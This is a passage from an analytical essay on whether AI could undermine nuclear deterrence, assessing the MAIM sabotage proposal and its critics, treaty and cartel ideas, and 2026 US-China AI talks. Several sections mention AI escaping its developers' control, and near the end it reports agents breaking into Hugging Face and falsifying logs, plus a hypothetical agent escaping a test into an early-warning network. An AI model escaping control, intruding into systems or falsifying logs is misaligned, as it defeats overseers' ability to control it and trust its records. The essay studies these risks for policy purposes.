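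If superintelligence could not meet that standard, China would have much less reason to attack. The United States might become far richer and better armed, but it still could not invade China without risking its own cities. China might still fear losing influence. Delaney counts a country as disempowered if it stops being a great power, and nuclear weapons might not prevent that. But states do not always fight to keep their rank. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it lost its superpower status and then broke apart in 1991, yet it did not attack the United States to save itself. Its decline was largely internal, however, so its leaders had no equivalent of a foreign data centre to blame.

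If superintelligence could overturn MAD, China would have a strong motive to sabotage a US project to build it, but China's nuclear weapons would deter retaliation only until the United States could disarm it. After that, the United States could answer an attack on a data centre with an attack on China's nuclear forces. MAIM therefore has to succeed while the saboteur can still deter retaliation, and escalating slowly uses up that time. Suppose an intelligence recursion would produce a disarming capability in 12 months. If China's spies needed four months to confirm the recursion and its leaders needed two more to decide what to do, China would have six months left for sabotage, negotiation and further sabotage. If the recursion took only six months, China would reach its decision just as its deterrent failed. Its leaders might therefore skip the gentler steps, which are meant to prevent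 a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after recursion begins. The ladder could work as they intend if the gap is years, but if it is months, China would have to act before the recursion began, on much weaker evidence.

The dilemma does not arise if the motive for sabotage is fear of losing control of AI, because nuclear weapons offer no protection against an AI that has escaped its developers. China would then have a reason to stop a reckless American project even if it was sure that its own deterrent would survive. This is the best answer to the charge that MAIM contradicts itself, but it changes what the saboteur wants. A government worried about losing control should also restrain its own laboratories, and should tolerate a foreign project that it could see was safe. It would also have to be worried in the first place, and Delaney notes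 that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

### How much sabotage uncertainty can justify

China would have a motive for the sabotage that MAIM threatens even if it were only unsure whether its deterrent would survive superintelligence. It could, without contradiction, be confident that its missiles would deter an attack today and doubt that they would deter one in three years. It is harder to say how much risk that motive can justify.

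Sabotage usually delays the danger rather than removing it. Delaney counts China's attacks as significant if they delay American AI by at least six months. Suppose each attack causes a delay of exactly six months, and China needs five years to strengthen its forces or catch up in AI. It would have to attack ten times, and each attack might lead to nuclear war. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war per attack that China could accept if it thought domination was as bad as nuclear war, every attack worked and the danger ended after five years.

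| Chance that the rival's AI would lead to domination | Acceptable risk if one attack is enough | Acceptable risk per attack if ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.7% |

A government that largely agreed with Fearon, and put the danger at 2 per cent, could justify a series of secret cyberattacks if each had less than a one in 500 chance of causing nuclear war. It could not justify repeatedly firing missiles at the American mainland, though a government that put the danger at 50 per cent might. Mild uncertainty is therefore enough to justify the lower steps of the escalation ladder but not the threat of physical destruction at the top.

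An uncertain government can also hide or disperse its forces without attacking. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance could lead to arms races and more aggressive spying, but also reduce the pressure to strike first.

American uncertainty would also help MAIM. If Washington doubted that its new AI could find every Chinese weapon, it would still fear retaliation, and China's arsenal would protect China for longer. MAIM therefore works best if China worries that its deterrent is failing while the United States isn't confident that it has failed. This combination is quite plausible, since military planners tend to assume the worst about their own weaknesses. But an American leader who believed the claims made about the AI during a period of hype would fear retaliation less, which would weaken the deterrence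 MAIM relies on.

### Delaney's reconstruction

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. The first is that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China then attacks American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by six months. The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. He puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and each of the others at about 60 per cent, assuming that the earlier claims hold, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

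| Objection | Claim it mainly weakens |
|---|---|
| China's nuclear deterrent would survive | China expects to be disempowered |
| The gap in AI would stay small | China expects to be disempowered |
| China could not see what American laboratories were doing | China expects to be disempowered |
| No clear event would justify an attack | China attacks |
| An attack could lead to nuclear war | China attacks |
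| Sabotage would delay AI without stopping it | The United States backs down |
| Washington would think China was bluffing | The United States backs down |

Beliefs about nuclear deterrence affect more than one claim, and in different directions. If China became convinced that its deterrent would survive, the chance that it expected disempowerment might fall to 30 per cent, and the total would fall to 11 per cent. If both governments became convinced that the deterrent would fail, the chance that China expected disempowerment might be 95 per cent, but the United States would expect to gain much more from superintelligence. If the chance that it backed down were therefore only 30 per cent, the total would be 17 per cent. These changes are invented, but they illustrate why stronger evidence that superintelligence could disarm a rival would not automatically make MAIM more likely to work.

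The objection about a small gap is less damaging than it looks. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could keep up by stealing American models. In a comment on their essay, a reader defending the MAIM paper replied that stealing a model is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap. Theft would also be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But China might lack the computing power to make full use of a stolen model.

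### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on intelligence neither side is likely to have. Like Brundage, he warns that counting chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for an intelligence agency to follow.

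Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, several of them working at more than one site. If Chinese intelligence had a 2 per cent chance each year of mistaking any one laboratory's ordinary work for a recursion, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across 12 laboratories would be 22 per cent in a year and 70 per cent in five years. In Arnold's own example, the United States makes the mistake. It sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, concludes that China is surging towards superintelligence and sabotages it. Missing a real breakthrough would be at least as serious as a false alarm, so a frightened government has no safe way to resolve its doubts.

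Detecting a nuclear test was much easier than detecting a recursion, which would leave nothing comparable in the air. Modern War Institute notes that British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet explosion in 1949. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence.

Watching a rival more closely also increases the risk of theft, because spies who can monitor a project can also steal from it. American laboratories are poorly protected, which helps China watch them, but a government that thought a model might decide the balance of power would want to protect it much better. That protection could remove the visibility MAIM needs when it is most important.

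Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. They argue that agreed steps and inspections would make mistakes less likely than if states acted without a plan. This is fair if governments would consider sabotage anyway. It is less convincing if the proposal makes them more likely to consider it, since a government with no plans to bomb data centres could misread a rival's progress without bombing anyone.

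### Choosing a line to defend

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, assesses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a line that the rival has to cross before it can do harm, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it. Its ability and willingness to act must be believable. The threatened damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about such losses.

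He thinks the weakest part of MAIM is its red line, fully automated AI research. This comes very late in the process, perhaps too late for anyone to respond. A laboratory could also approach the line gradually, giving its AI a little more of the work each month, so that no single increase justified an attack. Moving the line back to AI capable of such research does not solve the problem. A company that builds a better programming assistant may also be building a better AI researcher, and its own staff may not know how capable the model is until they have given it new tools.

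The paper proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would make the line easier to monitor. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state's threat can't secure inspections until the state knows when to attack, and it would need the inspections to know that. Ordinary espionage could start the process, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat inspections as a later supplement to it. But states would then rely most on spies in the early years, when any agreement would be least developed.

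Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but have not said how devastating it would have to be. Nobody has brought down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO territory, who do not know exactly what would get them shot down but would probably be bolder if they knew that nothing would.

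These examples show that a state can deter without publishing an exact threshold. In both, though, the victim would know that something hostile had happened once the lights went out or the aircraft crossed the border. A training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better chatbot or a system that can automate research. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD dependable, and MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. That answers the objection that retaliation might fail, but it strengthens the objections about visibility and clear lines, because a state that strikes first has to predict what its rival will do instead of responding to an attack it knows has happened.

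Abecassis would rather move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, but governments would have to give up benefits from AI long before anyone could show that it was dangerous.

### When sabotage only causes delay

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question whether even a believable threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Their main point, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

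The arithmetic supports them if destroying the programme is the only penalty. Racing pays as long as (1 − *m*)*V* is greater than *K*, where *V* is the value of superintelligence to the state, *K* is the cost of the programme and *m* is the probability that sabotage stops it. If the prize is worth $20 trillion and the programme costs $500 billion, sabotage would need more than a 97.5 per cent chance of success to make racing a bad investment.

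Few methods of sabotage look that reliable. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but he had never seen it halt AI development. Engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, and a state can repair data centres or spread the work among several.

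Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is more fragile than this. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable links. They are probably right that a determined state could cause long delays today. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that a state could strike hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could wreck electronics and power grids and set American AI back by years. The most reliable form of sabotage may therefore be a nuclear attack, which the victim's arsenal exists to deter.

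A state could strengthen its threat by adding a punishment. If successful sabotage in the example also caused $20 trillion of further damage, a 49 per cent chance of success would be enough to make racing unprofitable. But damage on that scale would come from a major war, so the threat would no longer rest on AI's special vulnerability. It would be an ordinary nuclear or economic threat, and the rival could question whether the saboteur was willing to suffer the consequences.

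Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Protecting data centres takes money and effort that the rival could have spent on research. Threatening to sabotage only projects that use the riskiest methods might persuade it to use safer ones. If the rival kept racing despite repeated warnings, other states would learn how aggressive it was and could decide how to respond. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race and gather information, but it does not establish that the race would stop. The "sober next steps" they leave for the worst case would also bring back the full nuclear risk.

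### After an attack on data centres

China might try to avoid retaliation by hiding its role. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a project that keeps failing is a poor investment whoever is responsible. But they also say a state can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far. China would have to choose between hiding its role and making that warning clear, since American officials might blame an anonymous attack on criminals, an accident or the wrong country.

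A state with a large arsenal and weak AI has even more reason to attack. Delaney thinks Russia, which cannot otherwise compete, may be such a state. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. If Russia secretly attacked an American data centre while China was threatening to do so, the United States might retaliate against China.

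The damage could also spread further than the saboteur intended. A data centre that trains AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. If it also helped process warnings of a missile attack, American officials might read its destruction as the start of one. Moving data centres to the countryside would save lives but not remove this danger. To do that, governments would have to keep frontier training separate from military warning systems, and foreign governments would have to believe they had done so.

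Delaney expects Washington to prefer a settlement, and thinks an offer by China to restrain its own AI would help. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American laboratories while expanding its own. He recognises that backing down could look weak. A president might find it easier to slow AI for safety reasons than to admit that Chinese attacks had worked.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite American policy of promising massive retaliation, protecting data centres and hiding progress. This might deter a missile strike, but the promise would be hard to believe if a cyberattack set a laboratory back three months and killed nobody. China could exploit that doubt by keeping each attack small, just as an American laboratory could exploit unclear red lines by taking small steps towards automated research. The most likely result may be the one Abecassis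 saw in his exercises, in which both countries steadily damaged each other's projects but neither project stopped.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive attacks. That would make sabotage less tempting but would also remove the vulnerability MAIM depends on.

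## Other policies that assume deterrence will hold

Governments would have much less reason to sabotage each other's AI projects if they were sure that their nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence. Some writers explicitly argue for restraint on this basis. Others propose treaties or a balance between several AI powers. These arrangements would probably not last without the threat of nuclear retaliation, though the writers who propose them seldom discuss it.

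### Fearon's case against panic

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon discusses five security problems that RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd expect from AGI. AGI might suddenly produce "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, threaten people on its own initiative, or make relations between states less stable. Fearon thinks wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. If the United States can still destroy Chinese cities after China builds AGI, China cannot safely invade it or make extreme demands of it, so American leaders have no reason to panic about building AGI second.

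He would rather governments made their retaliatory forces harder to destroy and paid more attention to terrorists with engineered diseases. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate against such terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But biology would be harder to police, because the research that could help terrorists also has enormous peaceful benefits.

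Nuclear weapons cannot deter an AI that acts on its own initiative, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. If it is serious, racing looks even worse than he suggests, but attacking another country's reckless laboratory becomes easier to justify.

His conclusion also depends on how confident he is that deterrence will hold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing would raise a country's chance of building AGI first by 30 percentage points, and that an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war would do it 100 units of harm. Coming second would do it 10 units of harm if deterrence holds and 100 if it fails, because the winner could then dominate the loser.

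| Chance that deterrence holds | Expected cost of coming second | Extra risk of catastrophe worth accepting in order to race |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3% |
| 90% | 19 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 55 | 16.5% |
| 0% | 100 | 30% |

A 10 per cent chance that deterrence fails nearly doubles the risk that a government could justify taking. Fearon's argument is therefore much weaker if deterrence is likely, rather than certain, to hold. But the table overstates the case for racing, because it assumes that the rival does not speed up in response. If both countries race equally hard, neither improves its chance of winning and both face the extra danger. Brundage, in the same collection, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety.

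The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but they worry more than Fearon about the nuclear balance. Fearon argues against racing because he thinks deterrence is sturdy, while they count nuclear instability among the catastrophic risks that a race would increase. Like Fearon, they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Their case against racing would still hold if Fearon were wrong about deterrence, but a government that believed a rival was about to disarm it might race anyway.

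### Proxy wars and allies

Goldstein and Salib agree with Fearon that a country with a working deterrent could lose the AGI race and keep its territory, but they think it would lose its power to police the globe. They describe a convention that nuclear powers neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. A state with AGI could therefore start many such wars. This might greatly increase fighting around the world without greatly increasing the danger of all-out nuclear war, as long as the AGI power did not invade a nuclear-armed state. Their example is China expanding in the South China Sea after the United States has lost the race. They doubt China would believe an American nuclear threat to stop it.

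The convention is looser than they suggest. In 2022 Vladimir Putin hinted that he might use nuclear weapons to keep NATO out of the war in Ukraine. A country that kept losing proxy wars might make similar threats, especially if each defeat brought the fighting closer to something it considered vital. Superior weapons also do not guarantee victory, as the United States learned in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

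Fearon accepts that whoever uses AGI first on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. He compares this with the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance. He guesses that AGI would favour defence once several states had it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. But he admits that the only state with AGI might greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least in the short run, if it could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own.

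This gives the United States a reason to care about the race even if Fearon is right about invasion. Its promises to defend Japan, South Korea and other allies would be worth less if it could no longer win a war in Asia. Some allies might respond by building their own nuclear weapons. Fearon points to a cheaper remedy than winning the race, which is to move, hide and disperse conventional missiles as is done with nuclear ones. An ally with many hidden missiles could keep sinking an invader's ships after the first attack. But it would have to buy them before the war, and the AGI power would be trying to find them.

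If deterrence failed, the distinction between losing influence and losing territory would disappear. The winner could threaten the loser directly and would have little need for proxy wars.

### Precautions for either case

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold but are not certain. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani listed several "no-regrets" measures that governments should take whether or not a fast takeoff is coming.

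Governments should include AI experts in making nuclear policy and arrange regular discussions between nuclear specialists and people at the leading AI laboratories. An AI researcher may know that the next model will be much better at reading radar images but not know which images would expose a missile truck. A nuclear planner has the opposite problem. These measures would cost less than the others on the list, but nuclear specialists can discuss real weaknesses only with people who have security clearances.

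Lalwani also wants rigorous reviews of nuclear systems to find flaws that advanced AI could exploit, above all in cyberspace. A review is more useful the weaker deterrence is, because it might let a country fix a flaw before a rival discovers it. But a list of the flaws in a country's NC3 would be valuable to foreign spies. Reviewers would have to protect the list as carefully as the network itself, and engineers might need years to fix the flaws.

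Another recommendation is for officials to be careful when talking about the need to race or the importance of being first to a wonder weapon. Such talk frightens rivals about a weapon that will not exist if Fearon is right, and gives them a reason to act before the weapon is ready if he is wrong. Politicians who need public support for AI spending will find it harder to show this restraint.

Finally, Lalwani recommends keeping crisis channels open, persisting with arms control talks, and strengthening the ethical, political and legal limits on nuclear use. Crisis channels help most while both sides can still retaliate, because each then needs to convince the other that an alarming event was an accident. A state that could safely disarm its rival would have much less need to reassure it. The ethical and legal limits would then matter more, since they might be the only remaining restraint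 on that state.

### Protecting AI projects with nuclear threats

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how the United States and China could each dissuade the other from attacking its AI industry. A state can protect its laboratories, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive. Mueller is unusually open about the role of nuclear weapons. He thinks the American nuclear arsenal, along with conventional forces, may do much to discourage large attacks on American AI infrastructure, and that China's smaller arsenal does much the same for China.

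A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only against large attacks, since nobody expects a nuclear response to a corrupted training run. Mueller notes that attackers who expect to stay anonymous are also hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Protecting every laboratory, power line and employee would be expensive, and an attacker could choose any target the defender had neglected.

According to Mueller, a government can make its threat of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to escalate. MAIM, by contrast, needs data centres to be far from cities. A government therefore has to choose between placing data centres near civilians to deter attacks and placing them farther away to limit the harm an attack would do.

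If one side lost its nuclear deterrent, it would also lose this protection for its AI projects. If that side were China, the United States could bomb Chinese laboratories as freely as it bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and China might never catch up.

### A balance between several AI powers

Some proposals try to prevent any one state from gaining a decisive lead, such as the verified slowdown and sharing of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo proposes for the United States and China. His proposal implicitly depends on nuclear retaliation, because each government would need its arsenal to protect it against the other racing ahead while they negotiated and installed inspection equipment. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not take that protection for granted. In their scenario *AI 2027* (2025), American defence officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and whether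 a six-month lead might leave a rival defenceless. Slowing down and sharing AI would reduce that danger, since a smaller lead is less likely to let one state disarm the other.

Eric Drexler's hope that states could build systems useful only for defence also rests on an unstated assumption that nuclear deterrence will hold. The systems would take years to build, and one state would probably finish first. Its rivals would have to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation until they caught up.

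Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think ordinary arms control cannot work for AI, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see each country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead require military AI to be recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and keep other suppliers out of valuable markets.

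This could make ordinary military AI easier to monitor, but a program that finds missile trucks is most valuable when nobody knows it exists, so the state that owned it would have a strong reason to leave it unmarked. The cartel therefore works best if such programs cannot disarm another state, because then a state gains little by hiding one.

Nuclear weapons also make a balance among three or more powers more stable. Suppose three states have equally good AI and equally strong conventional forces. Without nuclear weapons, any two could combine against the third with twice its strength, so each would worry constantly about the other two forming an alliance. If all three can retaliate with nuclear weapons, two allies that attack the third still risk losing cities. AI that removed the ability to retaliate would bring back the older balance, in which a state's safety depended on its size and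 its allies. Britain and France would have more to fear from this than the United States or China.

### Treaties that halt AI development

A treaty to stop the development of superintelligence requires nuclear deterrence to survive only the AI that exists when governments sign it, whereas Fearon has to show that deterrence would survive superintelligence. The treaty may then stop anyone from building more dangerous AI.

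MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train AI. Members would track AI chips and check what the chips were being used for.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that treaty members should be prepared to destroy a forbidden data centre even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. They take the threat seriously but think superintelligence would be worse. Few governments would accept that comparison today. A treaty that depends on it would be hard to enforce against Russia or China, because a working nuclear deterrent protects a country even when it breaks a treaty.

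Deterrence also helps a treaty by reducing what a cheat could gain. Suppose a government gains *V* if it secretly builds superintelligence and loses *P* if inspectors catch it in time. It should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of being caught is above *V*/(*V* + *P*). If superintelligence would let it dominate the world, *V* might be ten times *P*, and inspectors would need a 91 per cent chance of catching it. If its rivals' nuclear weapons would still limit what it could do, *V* might be only half of *P*, and a 33 per cent chance would be enough.

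Working deterrents would also reduce *P*, since nobody could safely invade or bomb a nuclear-armed state that cheated. The other members would have to impose sanctions, withhold chips, carry out sabotage or resume their own AI projects. Resuming AI projects may be the most credible penalty, but it would end the treaty.

If deterrence failed during a secret breakout, the members that had kept to the treaty would be worse off than in an open race, because they would have fallen behind and could no longer punish the cheater. A treaty that stops AI at a low level of capability makes this less likely, because a cheater would have to advance further before it could disarm anyone.

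### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, neither of which mentions nuclear forces. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term for AI in general because President Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and has renamed it. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

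The channel would deal mainly with accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a government might use it if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents and agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Her recommendation is the clearest link between the channel and nuclear deterrence, but the governments have not announced any such arrangement.

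Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped during a test and entered an American early-warning network. A prompt call from Beijing might persuade Washington that an attack had not begun. But a government that had begun an attack could make the same call, so Beijing would need to provide evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might not be reliable. VOA notes that when hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

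In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China and that the agreement was unrelated to that competition.

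A nuclear launch is presumably a major military action, so Bessent's wording would cover it. But the Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden was narrower but clearer, because it specifically covered the decision to use nuclear weapons.

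Even a precise promise to keep humans involved would not protect either country's ability to retaliate. An AI could find every missile truck, plan the attack and assign the warheads, and a president could then order the launch. The agreement would make it harder for a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, but it would not stop a deliberate disarming strike. A rule against tracking the other side's missile submarines would address that danger more directly, but neither government has announced one.

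Nuclear arsenals did come up in Shenzhen, at a separate meeting that included Putin. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* reports that Trump wanted to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, and wants China to join a successor to New START. Analysts expected no major agreement, partly because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, which gives it less reason to accept limits.

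Negotiating over AI and nuclear weapons separately could lead to a mistake, because the right number of weapons depends partly on how well AI can find them. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, it would have a 5 per cent chance of destroying all of 300 targets and a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of 100. A treaty that removed two-thirds of a country's launchers could therefore make a disarming strike much more tempting. Cutting the attacker's warheads would make a strike less tempting, because it would have fewer to use on decoys and on large areas where a truck carrying a launcher might be hiding. Negotiators who expect AI to improve the search for launchers should therefore prefer to cut the number of warheads on each missile rather than the number of launchers.
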